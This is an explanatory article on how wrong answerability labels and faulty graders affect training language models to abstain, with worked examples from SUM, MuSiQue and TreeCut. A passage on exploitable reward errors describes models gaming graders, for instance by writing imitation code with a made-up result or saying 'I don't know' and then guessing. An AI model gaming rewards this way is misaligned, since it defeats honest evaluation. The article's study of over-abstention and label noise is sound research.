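# How wrong answerability labels change when language models abstain

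## What answerability labels are and how training uses them

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question, for instance by replying "I don't know". Developers teach models to abstain by example, using a large set of questions. They give each question an answerability label, which indicates whether the model should answer or decline. Programs and other language models produce most of these labels, and some are wrong.

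Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had a language model rewrite competition mathematics problems to make them unsolvable. One original problem asks for the angle between the hour and minute hands of a clock at 2:15. The rewritten version says that the two hands form an angle at that time and then asks, "What is the previous angle?" It is labeled "unanswerable", but a reader who takes "the previous angle" to be the one just mentioned can work it out. The minute hand is at 90° and the hour hand is at 67.5°, so the angle is 22.5°. A model trained on this label gets credit for "I don't know" and none for 22.5°. Whether a few thousand such labels do damage depends on what they have in common and on how training uses them.

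### Two reasons to decline

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention research, groups the reasons for declining by whether they lie in the question, the model's knowledge or human values. Refusals based on human values, such as declining to help with a crime, depend on policy and are a separate subject. However, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that they share part of their internal mechanism with refusals for lack of knowledge. With values set aside, "should decline" can mean either that the problem lies in the question or that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

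Under the first meaning, the question has no determinate answer. It may leave out necessary information. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. The leading models of the time often answered questions in this test when they should have declined. A question can also rest on a false premise or refer to more than one thing. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives the example "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" More than one film has that title, and adding "2006" before "film" makes the question answerable.

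Under the second meaning, an answer exists but this particular model does not know it. The label then depends on both the question and the model, so a stronger model may need the opposite label. This kind of label, set by whether the model answered the question correctly, is a knowledge label.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that the two meanings also correspond to different signals inside models. Wagner sorted questions from SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, into three groups: those the model answered correctly, those with an answer that the model got wrong, and those with no determinate answer. One measure was the model's confidence in its answer, computed from the probabilities of the words it produced. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, average confidence in standardized units was 0.77 for the first group, −0.23 for the second and −0.05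 for the third, so confidence hardly distinguished a wrong answer from an impossible question. The other measure was a simple classifier applied to the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it computes while processing the question. The classifier's averages were 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90, so it grouped the wrongly answered questions with the correctly answered ones.

Models may represent answerability less cleanly than the hidden-state classifiers' scores suggest. Those classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, but a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. On CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions whose wording is a weaker clue to answerability, the hidden-state classifiers dropped to between 0.69 and 0.73, and confidence scored only 0.50 to 0.58.

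The middle group, questions that have an answer but not one this model can give, is difficult to label because it should be marked "answer" under the first meaning and "decline" under the second. A training set that mixes the two conventions will give very similar questions opposite labels even if nobody has made a mistake, so a count of label errors means little unless we know which convention the labels follow. It is also unclear where this group ends and unanswerable questions begin. Itai and colleagues use a novel that does not exist as their example of missing model knowledge, while Wagner classifies questions about invented countries as unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues include questions about events later than the model's training data, which a newer model could answer.

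### The two label errors

Once the convention is fixed, a label can go wrong in two ways.

| | Label: answer | Label: decline |
|---|---|---|
| **Model should answer** | correct label (share 1 − α) | false-unanswerable label (share α) |
| **Model should decline** | false-answerable label (share β) | correct label (share 1 − β) |

The clock question has a false-unanswerable label, and the dog question would have a false-answerable label if it were marked "answer". α is a share of the questions the model should answer and β is a share of the questions it should decline, so each row of the table adds up to 1.

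The share of "decline" labels that are wrong can be much higher than α, because α is measured over all answerable questions. Suppose a dataset has 900 questions that should be answered and 100 that should be declined, with α at 5% and β at 10%. Then 45 questions are wrongly labeled "decline" and 90 are correctly labeled "decline", so a third of the examples meant to teach abstention are wrong. An auditor who samples only questions labeled "decline" would estimate that one-third error rate, but could not calculate α from it without knowing the mix of questions in the whole dataset.

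*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1, since otherwise the labels are not a useful guide to the true class. With α at 60% and β at 40%, for example, 60% of answerable questions and 60% of unanswerable ones are marked "decline", so a learner gains nothing from the mark. If the rates sum to more than 1, "decline" is more common on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones.

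### Measuring what the model does

Label errors are faults in the data, and the faults they may cause in the model need separate measures. Over-abstention is the share of answerable questions that the model declines. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that it declines, and under-abstention is the remaining share, which it answers.

Recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, is a poor guide by itself. On a test with six answerable questions and four unanswerable ones, a model that refuses everything has 100% recall. A model that declines three of the unanswerable questions and, by mistake, one answerable question has only 75% recall, even though it answers the other five answerable questions.

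| | Abstention recall | Under-abstention | Over-abstention | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 4/4 = 100% | 0% | 6/6 = 100% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Declines selectively | 3/4 = 75% | 25% | 1/6 = 17% | 3/4 = 75% |

The useless model that refuses everything has the best recall. Its precision, the share of its refusals that were right, is low in this case, and Kirichenko and colleagues report precision to catch such models, along with F1, which combines precision and recall. But precision depends on the mix of questions. If nine of the ten questions deserved a refusal, the same model would reach 90% precision. Over-abstention does not shift in this way, because it is measured only on answerable questions.

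Real models can behave much as the first row describes. When Wagner instructed the model Qwen2.5-7B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 76% of the CREPE questions that contained one and 78% of those that did not.

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) defines two related measures that compare the trained model with an earlier version of itself. The over-conservativeness score is how often the trained model declines questions that the earlier version answered correctly, and the prudence score is how often it declines questions that the earlier version could not answer. The overall honesty score averages prudence with one minus over-conservativeness, so a model that refuses every question scores 50%, as does one that never refuses.

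### In supervised fine-tuning the label becomes text

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a target text after each question, and the answerability label determines that text. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely adopted method. They ask the model every training question once, then put the question in a "certain" set if the model's prediction matches the reference answer and in an "uncertain" set if it doesn't. In their main version, the target is the reference answer plus "I am sure" or "I am unsure"; in an alternative, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer. Yang and colleagues instead sample several responses per question, mark the question as known if the share of correct responses reaches a threshold, and use a stock apology as the target for the rest. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), which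 adapts R-Tuning for models that look up documents, also uses "I don't know" as the target for questions outside the model's knowledge.

Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the target:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. The question's tokens do not count towards the loss. If the model gives every token of "I don't know" a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.0, and if it gives each a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Each update adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and the formula has no term for whether the label was right.

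The harm a wrong label does therefore depends on the form of the training target. When a refusal replaces the answer, a false-unanswerable label trains the model to refuse a question it should have learned to answer. If the target keeps the answer and adds "I am unsure", the model still trains on the correct answer, 22.5°, and only the expression of doubt is wrong. A false-answerable label does a different kind of harm, because an unanswerable question has no true answer and any answer used as the target must be made up.

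But over-abstention after fine-tuning does not prove that the labels were wrong. Wen and colleagues report that tuning on abstention data can make models too conservative in general, and they do not trace this effect to label errors.

### In reinforcement learning the label decides what earns reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying supplied text, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. A grader, which is a program or another model, decides whether an answer is correct. Graders also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, write ρ+ for the rate at which a grader accepts wrong responses and ρ− for the rate at which it rejects correct ones.

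The answerability label comes in one step earlier, as a switch between two rules. In the scheme of Shi and colleagues, a question marked answerable pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a refusal. A question marked unanswerable pays 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for any answer. (The ternary reward of Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, does without the switch, by paying a fixed amount for abstention between the reward for success and that for error.)

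Many training runs turn these rewards into updates with GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, 64 of them in that work. Each response then receives an advantage, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model writes four responses to the clock question: two reach 22.5°, one says 30° because it forgets that the hour hand moves on after two o'clock, and one abstains. Shi and colleagues trained with a different algorithm, PPO, but their reward rule gives these figures under GRPO:

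| Response | Reward, label "answer" | Advantage | Reward, label "decline" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5° | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 22.5° | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 30° | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| I don't know | 0 | −1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |

The wrong label reverses the sign for both correct responses. It also removes the difference between 22.5° and 30°, so the model learns no geometry from this question. The abstention receives the largest push in the table.

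If all four responses had attempted an answer, the "decline" label would have given each a reward of 0. A group with equal rewards produces no gradient, as Gupta and Joshi note, so the wrong label would have had no effect that time. In supervised fine-tuning, a wrong target always affects training. *DeepSeekMath* describes both methods with a single formula, in which supervised fine-tuning gives every text in its dataset the same weight of 1, whereas GRPO weights the model's own responses by their relative reward. A wrong label therefore affects GRPO training only when the responses in a group earn different rewards.

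### Kinds of error

Two datasets with the same α can still affect a model differently, depending on which questions are mislabeled. The simplest case is random noise, in which every label has the same chance of flipping. If a corrupted file reversed 3% of labels at random, α and β would both be 3%. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, call this symmetric noise.

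Under class-conditional noise, the chance of an error depends only on the true class. If a pipeline loses 8% of its reference answers at random and marks every question without a reference as one to decline, then α is 8% and β is zero, and an answerable geometry problem is as likely to be mislabeled as an answerable history question. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes such noise with a transition matrix, which gives the probability that each true class receives each label. For answerability, that matrix is the two-by-two table above.

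Question-dependent noise, which the general literature calls instance-dependent, affects some kinds of question more than others. For example, a string-matching program may treat "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers (Gupta and Joshi). If that program sets knowledge labels, the false-unanswerable ones will be concentrated on questions whose answers can be written in several ways, and a model could learn to decline questions with fractional answers. The average α would not show this. Some evidence, though not from abstention, suggests that the structure of noise matters apart from its rate. On image and table data, Islam and colleagues found that two popular methods for learning from noisy labels failed under one kind of instance-dependent noise but handled another kind at comparable rates.

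An exploitable error is a fault in the reward that the model can learn to trigger by changing its output. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) contrast such errors with random ones, which for them include class-conditional errors in the reward. In their arithmetic experiments, they made the grader accept any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly went on reasoning correctly, but when it was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with a made-up result. When the grader accepted answers that were close to correct, the grader's false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps.

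For abstention, the equivalent would be a grader that counts any response containing "I don't know" as a refusal. On questions marked "decline", a model could then earn the reward by writing the phrase and guessing an answer, such as 30°, in the next sentence. This kind of grading error becomes more frequent as the model learns to exploit it, whereas the share of wrong labels in a fixed dataset stays constant during training.

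## Errors made when questions are edited to be unanswerable

Answerable questions are easy to collect from textbooks, competitions and websites, but people rarely write down questions that have no answer. Researchers therefore often create unanswerable questions by editing answerable ones, for instance by deleting a number from a mathematics problem. They label the edited question "decline" because they, or the model that made the edit, meant it to be unanswerable, but the label is wrong if the question can still be answered.

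Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a successful deletion exactly. Let P be the premises of a problem, Q its question, and F(P, Q) the set of answers that follow logically from the premises. Removing one premise leaves a smaller set P′. The edit has worked if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

The labels are correct when the original question has exactly one answer and the edited version has none or several. If the edited version still has exactly one answer, its label is false-unanswerable. If the original never had exactly one answer, its label is false-answerable, and careful editing can't fix that.

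### Building SUM

The clock question comes from SUM, short for Synthetic Unanswerable Math. Shi and colleagues built it from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 mathematics problems drawn largely from competitions, and set 300 problems aside for testing. They asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, to make problems from the collection unanswerable. Their instructions described five kinds of edit, with an example of each. Shi and colleagues do not break failures down by kind of edit, so the last column below lists possible failures.

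| Kind of edit | Example from the instructions | How an answer can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Key information deletion | A sponsored "5-kilometer race" becomes "a race" | The deleted fact follows from the rest of the problem |
| Ambiguous key information | "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20" | Other conditions narrow the range to one value |
| Unrealistic conditions | A machine makes 30 cans every 0 minutes | The arithmetic still works, as with 2.5 oranges in each of four boxes |
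| Unrelated objects | Three people share marbles and the question asks about a fourth | The new wording can still refer to something in the problem, as in the clock question |
| Question deletion | A problem about two sisters' ages ends with "How?" | The reader can guess the missing question |

For each problem, o3-mini chose the most suitable kind of edit, or replied "I can't" if no reasonable edit existed. Shi and colleagues allowed this reply because a forced edit can be absurd, such as starting the clock problem with "At 25:15 o'clock". They also told the model to avoid phrases such as "unspecified" and "missing", because these would reveal that a question had been edited. After each edit, o3-mini had to try to solve the new problem, and edit it again if it succeeded.

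That last check cannot distinguish a problem with no answer from one that is too hard for o3-mini, because the editing stops whenever o3-mini fails to solve the edited problem. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, describes the same confusion in data filtering, where a weaker model would probably have discarded many hard problems as unsolvable. In SUM, the confusion would concentrate wrong "decline" labels on hard problems. This question-dependent noise could teach a model to decline whenever a problem looks difficult. This is a conjecture, since Shi and colleagues do not report error rates by difficulty.

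### Two edits that leave an answer

Shi and colleagues illustrate deletion with a competition problem. Someone writes consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The edit deletes "beginning with 1".

Checking this edit takes some work. The average equals 602/17, and the remaining numbers must add up to a whole number, so the count of remaining numbers is a multiple of 17. Erasing one number from a run of consecutive integers moves the average by at most 1/2, which fixes where each possible run can start. Four runs fit:

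| Numbers on the blackboard | Erased number |
|---|---|
| 27 to 44 | 37 |
| 18 to 52 | 21 |
| 10 to 61 | 40 |
| 1 to 69 | 7 |

The edited problem has four answers, so "decline" is the right label. (The trained model whose response Shi and colleagues print does decline, but its stated reason, that infinitely many combinations would fit, is false.)

If the average were 5 7/9, or 52/9, the same deletion would leave the problem answerable. The count of remaining numbers must be a multiple of 9. If it were 18 or more, the average would be at least 9.5, so exactly nine numbers remain and the blackboard held ten. The only run of ten that fits is 1 to 10. Its total is 55 and the remaining numbers add up to 52, so the erased number is 3. The deleted words follow from the rest of the problem, so the edited version has the same single answer as the original and its "decline" label would be false.

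An editor who judges by the form of the edit would label both versions "decline". *ReverseMath* (2026) hides a number in a problem and asks for it. To check for such leaks, it uses a language model to reject any problem in which the hidden value is visible or "trivially recoverable". The starting number in the second blackboard problem can be recovered, but not trivially, so this kind of check could miss it.

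Other edits leave the question answerable because readers fill the gap with an ordinary assumption. Suppose a shop sells an appliance for $100, and a television advertisement offers it for three payments of $30 plus a handling charge of $8. A buyer saves $2 by ordering from the advertisement. If the edit deletes only "of $8", the problem mentions a charge without giving its amount, so nobody can work out the saving. If the edit deletes the whole phrase about the charge, most readers will take the three payments as the full price and answer $10. There might be a further charge, but that is true of every word problem about prices.

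Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, report a similar case from SUM. A model added a $9.99 handling charge that the edited problem never mentions, and they count its answer as a hallucination. The invented charge was certainly an error, but whether the model should have declined or calculated without a charge depends on what remains in the problem after the edit. This can be hard to settle because P, in the notation of Fan and colleagues, includes unstated premises, and two careful people can disagree about which ones belong there.

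### What the quality check measured

Two of SUM's authors reviewed 300 random samples from each of o3-mini and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model they had considered for the editing. They did not use crowd workers because many of the problems need olympiad-level mathematics. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits and 66.78% of GPT-4o's correct, so they chose o3-mini. Shi and colleagues give no counts, but their test set holds 246 human-verified problems, and 246 out of 283 is 86.93%. That would mean o3-mini declined to edit 17 of its 300 problems. With a sample of 283, the error rate is between about 10% and 17%.

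Some of the faulty edits probably still have the correct label. Shi and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lower score mainly to questions that were "still answerable or trivially broken". A question about a clock at 25:15 is a poor training example, but it has no answer, so "decline" is the right label. Since 13% of o3-mini's edits failed the check, at most 13% were still answerable, unless the reviewers overlooked a solution.

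That possibility is real, because the reviewers often disagreed before they settled their differences by discussion. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.519. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of items on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same mix of verdicts at random. If each reviewer called 87% of the edits correct, pₑ is 0.87² + 0.13², or 0.774, and a kappa of 0.519 implies that p₀ was 0.89. The reviewers would then have disagreed on 11% of the edits, nearly as many as they finally judged faulty. When one reviewer called an edit faulty, the other would have agreed only about 58% of the time.

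*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher kappas for a similar task. Its trained annotators judged whether model-written problems were sound, and reached a kappa of 0.88 on grade-school problems and 0.72 on competition problems. But half of the questions in that dataset are flawed, so pₑ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.72 means that the annotators disagreed on 14% of the competition problems. That is slightly more than the 11% estimated for SUM, where people with mathematical training also reviewed hard problems. SUM's kappa is low partly because faulty edits are rare in it, and its reviewers may have been just as careful.

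The 13% is also a share of "decline" labels, whereas α is a share of answerable questions. Shi and colleagues trained on 40,007 problems and replaced different fractions of them with edited versions. Replacing 10% leaves about 36,000 unedited problems and adds about 4,000 edited ones, of which at most about 520 are still answerable. If all the unedited problems are sound, α is at most 1.4%. With half of the problems replaced and the same error rate, α is up to 11.6%.

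### Other ways to make unanswerable questions

Human writers can do the editing instead. For SQuAD 2.0, crowd workers read a passage and wrote questions that it does not answer. A false-unanswerable label arises when the passage answers the question in words that the writer overlooked. Human annotators also edited the mathematics problems in UMWP, a dataset of 2,600 answerable and 2,600 unanswerable questions. A person who alters a school problem can usually see whether it still has an answer, but the blackboard problem suggests that this is less often true of harder problems.

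Several groups let a program or model make the edit and then filter the results. Fan and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and deleted one numerical condition at random from each. Human reviewers then removed those that were "still solvable in some way", leaving 582. The paper does not report how many they removed, which would have directly estimated how often random deletion fails. For the competition problems in MATH-500, Fan and colleagues found no workable rule, so they read all 500 and picked 58 that could lose a premise. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) used the model DeepSeek-R1 to split each problem into a goal, premises and background, then removed the goal or disturbed the premises. After several rounds of verification, it had 5,350 incomplete training problems. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) also instructs a model to remove critical information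 from a problem without introducing a contradiction.

#### Removing the supporting paragraph

When a question comes with a text, researchers can make it unanswerable by removing the answer from the text. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) did this in *MuSiQue* for questions that take two to four steps to answer, where each question came with 20 paragraphs. To answer "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", for example, the reader must first find Sam Nujoma and then his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. To make an unanswerable version of a question, they picked one step at random and rebuilt the set of paragraphs so that none contained the answer to that step.

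The method removes paragraphs that contain a particular name, but the remaining paragraphs may still provide the answer. For example, if every paragraph that names Nujoma is removed but another calls Pohamba the second president of Namibia, the question is still answerable. One of the authors read 50 questions from the finished dataset, both answerable and unanswerable, and agreed with the label on 45. This suggests an error rate of 10%, though with such a small sample the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%. Trivedi and colleagues do not say how many of the five disagreements concerned questions marked unanswerable.

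A simpler version relies on existing annotations. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) uses data in which a similar paragraph from the same article replaces the one that annotators marked as containing the answer. The "unanswerable" label is correct only if the unmarked replacement does not contain the answer too. But annotators may not have marked every paragraph with the answer, and a similar paragraph in the same article is a likely place for it to appear again. Trivedi and colleagues designed their method around names partly to avoid relying on incomplete annotations.

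Models can still answer some questions correctly after the text has been edited to make them unanswerable. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) gave four models MuSiQue questions with the full text and then with the officially unanswerable version. The models repeated their correct answer on 18.3% to 22.4% of the questions they had answered correctly with the full text. A model can remember the answer from earlier training or guess it from clues, so these percentages are not estimates of label errors. But even when the label "decline" is right about the text, training can penalize a correct answer.

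#### Building the gap in

The safest labels come from problems that a program writes from scratch. *TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025) generates word problems about food prices in which each price depends on one other price. In one example, a burger costs $14, three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, and a BLT sandwich costs $13 less than three eggs. An egg therefore costs $8 and the sandwich $11. To make the problem unanswerable, the program deletes one of the statements that connect the known price to the price asked for, such as the one relating eggs to burgers. This leaves one equation with two unknowns, so the sandwich's price cannot be determined.

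Ouyang reports no error rate for the labels, but the method is unlikely to produce wrong ones except through programming mistakes. The answerable versions also appear sound, since o3-mini solved all of them at all four difficulty levels. On the easiest unanswerable problems, however, o3-mini gave an answer 42% of the time. Ouyang checked 20 of these responses by hand and found that in all of them the model had assumed that a dish costs the same at every restaurant. In one case it therefore concluded that a lasagna costs $11 at one restaurant, although the problem doesn't imply that the prices are equal and states that a lasagna costs $6 at the other. Unlike in the appliance example, the conventional assumption here contradicts the problem, so the label is correct.

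The guarantee limits variety, because every TreeCut problem follows the same few templates. *MIRA-Math* (2026) extends the idea to several families of mathematics problems. Its program starts from a complete problem, withholds one necessary fact, and requires that exactly one answer be consistent once that fact is restored. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses solvers and search programs, which can establish that no solution exists, to verify puzzles and mazes, but relies on repeated checks by language models and manual review for competition mathematics.

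### Source problems that never had an answer

All the editing methods assume that the original problem was answerable, and it usually keeps its "answer" label in the training set. One original that Shi and colleagues print as an example appears to break this assumption. It asks for n, given a polynomial P of degree 3n with these values:

- 2 at 0, 3, …, 3n
- 1 at 1, 4, …, 3n − 2
- 0 at 2, 5, …, 3n − 4
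- 730 at 3n + 1

That makes 3n + 1 values, exactly enough to determine a polynomial of degree 3n or less. A suitable polynomial therefore exists for n = 2, n = 3 and other values, so the problem has no single answer. The list is missing one value, P(3n − 1) = 0. With that value restored, n must be 4.

The edited version exchanges the last entries of two lists, so that P(3n − 2) has to be both 1 and 0. A reader who takes this for a misprint and corrects it recovers the complete problem, whose answer is 4. An obvious correction therefore gives the version labeled unanswerable a single answer, which the version labeled answerable lacks.

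Such faults are common in problems that models write. *RePro* (2026) distinguishes rewritten problems that are ill-defined, those with conflicting conditions, and those with a wrong reference answer. In *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026) had five models write 10,000 new questions based on NuminaMath, a large collection of math problems. In preliminary work, they found flaws in fewer than 30% of the raw questions. The share is higher in their published benchmark, 848 out of 2,147, because they favored suspect questions when choosing what experts would label.

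Some flawed questions are still answerable. Of the 848 flawed questions, 300 contained contradictory conditions, 171 broke a basic rule of mathematics (a negative area, for example) and 115 lacked a necessary condition. The other 262 had stray instructions or language errors, which often don't affect the mathematics. The rate of false-answerable labels in such a pool should therefore be lower than the rate of flawed questions.

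Shen and colleagues also built a filter, MathQ-Verify, in which a model breaks a question into its conditions and goals and checks them in five stages. With DeepSeek-R1 as the model, 13% of the questions that passed were flawed. Requiring five models to agree cut this to under 8% but also threw out half of the sound questions.

Problems written by people seem to have fewer flaws, though the evidence is thin. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level problems, four doctoral students in mathematics rated statements they felt familiar enough to review, and gave 93.5% the top score for assumptions and well-posedness. Some of the remaining 6.5% may have had only minor gaps. Checking models' answers against a reference answer cannot settle such cases. When neither of two models reached the reference answer to a problem, either the models or the answer could have been wrong,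 so *Big-Math* (2025) discarded the problem. *MATH-Beyond* (2025), which draws partly on DeepScaleR, also filters its source problems for correctness and clarity.

Trivedi and colleagues warn in MuSiQue that small faults add up in questions with several steps. Each MuSiQue question combines simpler ones from older datasets. If 5% of the simple questions were faulty, 19% of the four-step questions would contain at least one fault. The team therefore dropped every simple question that none of five trained models could answer even partly.

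Editing, crowd-writing and paragraph removal tend to raise α, because the "decline" label depends on someone not seeing an answer. Faulty source problems raise β, regardless of how the unanswerable problems are made. Programs such as TreeCut avoid most errors of both kinds because they also generate the answerable version.

Unanswerable questions are usually the smaller group, so even a few faulty source questions can make β large. In SUM's mixture with 10% edited problems, if 1% of the 36,000 unedited problems had no single answer, 360 unanswerable problems would be labeled answerable. Roughly 3,480 of the edited problems are truly unanswerable, so β would be about 9%. If 5% of the sources were faulty, β would be 34%, while α would stay below 2%.

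## Errors made when a model's own answers set the label

Nobody can tell from reading a question whether a particular model knows the answer, so developers set knowledge labels by checking the model's answers against an answer key. Such a label can be wrong even when the question and the key are sound.

### The procedure

The method goes back to R-Tuning and *Alignment for Honesty*, both from 2023. A question gets the label "answer" if the share of the model's answers that the grader accepts reaches a threshold τ. Otherwise the label is "decline", and a refusal usually replaces the answer as the training target.

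Zhang and colleagues, who introduced R-Tuning, ask each question once. Yang and colleagues ask ten times and set τ at 0.1, so one right answer is enough. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also ask ten times but require every answer to be right.

These rules can give the same question opposite labels. If a model gets a trivia question right five times in ten, Yang and colleagues label it "answer" and Cheng and colleagues label it "decline". If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, its chance of ten right answers in ten tries is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so Cheng and colleagues' stricter rule labels the question "decline" with probability 0.65. They describe this policy as conservative, and it is a deliberate choice rather than a mistake.

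Let p be the chance that the model's next answer to the question is right. The correct label is "answer" if p is at least the threshold τ, and errors arise when the labeling procedure misestimates p or when p changes afterwards. p is an imperfect measure of what the model knows because it describes only one wording of the question. Yang and colleagues note that rephrasing a question can make a model fail where it would otherwise succeed.

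### Correct answers that the grader rejects

A grader that rejects correct answers makes p look too low. When the procedure asks each question only once, every such rejection becomes a false-unanswerable label.

According to measurements collected in Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, rule-based graders, which compare answers by fixed rules, rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right.

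The survey also cites an audit in *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers were correct. The researchers had a small reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times. They graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program, and passed the rejected ones to two language models. They counted an answer as correct only if both models accepted it. When they checked 200 of the answers both models had accepted by hand, 199 were correct. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and by notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

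The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The grader's false-negative rate, ρ−, which is the share of correct answers it rejects, is lower. There were about a million answers, four to each of 250,000 problems. If nearly all the answers the grader accepted were correct, it rejected 87,000 of about 860,000 correct answers, so ρ− is roughly 10%. Another study in the survey measured 10.4% for a rule-based grader on MATH-500.

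The 38.5% matters more for knowledge labels, however. If a developer used this grader on this model and asked each question once, more than a third of the "decline" labels would go to questions the model had just answered correctly.

Whether an answer is marked correct depends heavily on how the grader is set up. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent answers. The answer key can also be incomplete. One group of researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately bad labels, but 16.4% were correct and had been marked wrong because the key left out valid answers or the grader failed to match them.

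Graders may also reject correct answers more often when the questions are hard. One grader without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Knowledge labels from such a grader would teach a model to decline hard problems it can solve.

Using a language model to grade answers does not necessarily help. On MATH-500, one such grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, while a rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers in the same test. Accepting a wrong answer can produce a false-answerable label, and both kinds of grading error distort the rewards in reinforcement learning.

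Most knowledge labels concern facts rather than mathematics, and there is less evidence about grading factual answers. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, in which checking whether the key appears anywhere in the response agreed with human judges about 90% of the time. This check could reject "the Big Apple" when the key is "New York", and accept "either Sydney or Canberra" when the key is "Canberra". The disagreement of about 10% includes both kinds of error, so it doesn't give ρ−.

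Small differences in the matching rule may also affect the labels. Zhang and colleagues look for the reference answer only in the first few tokens of the response, so a correct answer after a long preamble is marked wrong. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, require an exact match when they set labels, but accept any response that contains the reference answer when they test the model. Under the strict rule, fewer than half of LLaMA-3-8B's sampled answers were correct on 48% of the TriviaQA training questions, while under the loose rule it answered 67% of the test questions correctly. The matching rule probably explains only part of this gap, because the labels came from randomly sampled answers and the test used the model's most probable ones.

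### Too few answers

Suppose that a model gets a question right 60% of the time and the threshold is one half, so the correct label is "answer". If the procedure asks once, it labels the question "decline" with probability 0.40. If it asks ten times, the question fails only when four or fewer answers are right:

P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(10, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.17, with k running from 0 to 4

Suppose the grader also rejects a fifth of correct answers. Each answer then passes with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the same calculation gives 0.43.

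| Answers per question | Chance of a wrong "decline" label, perfect grader | Chance if the grader rejects a fifth of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

With a perfect grader, more answers nearly eliminate the error. With the faulty grader, a hundred answers do worse than ten, because they give a more precise estimate of 0.48, which is below the threshold. (Ten answers do better than one here only because five out of ten counts as a pass.)

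In general, an answer passes with probability

p(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+

where ρ+ is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. With ρ− at 0.2 and ρ+ at zero, this reaches one half only when p is at least 0.625. Questions with p between 0.5 and 0.625 therefore tend to get the wrong label however often the developer asks.

This calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent. But a program that can't match "0.5" with a reference answer of "1/2" will reject "0.5" every time the model gives it. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures on eight answers to the same question, though the difficulty of the question may account for some of it.

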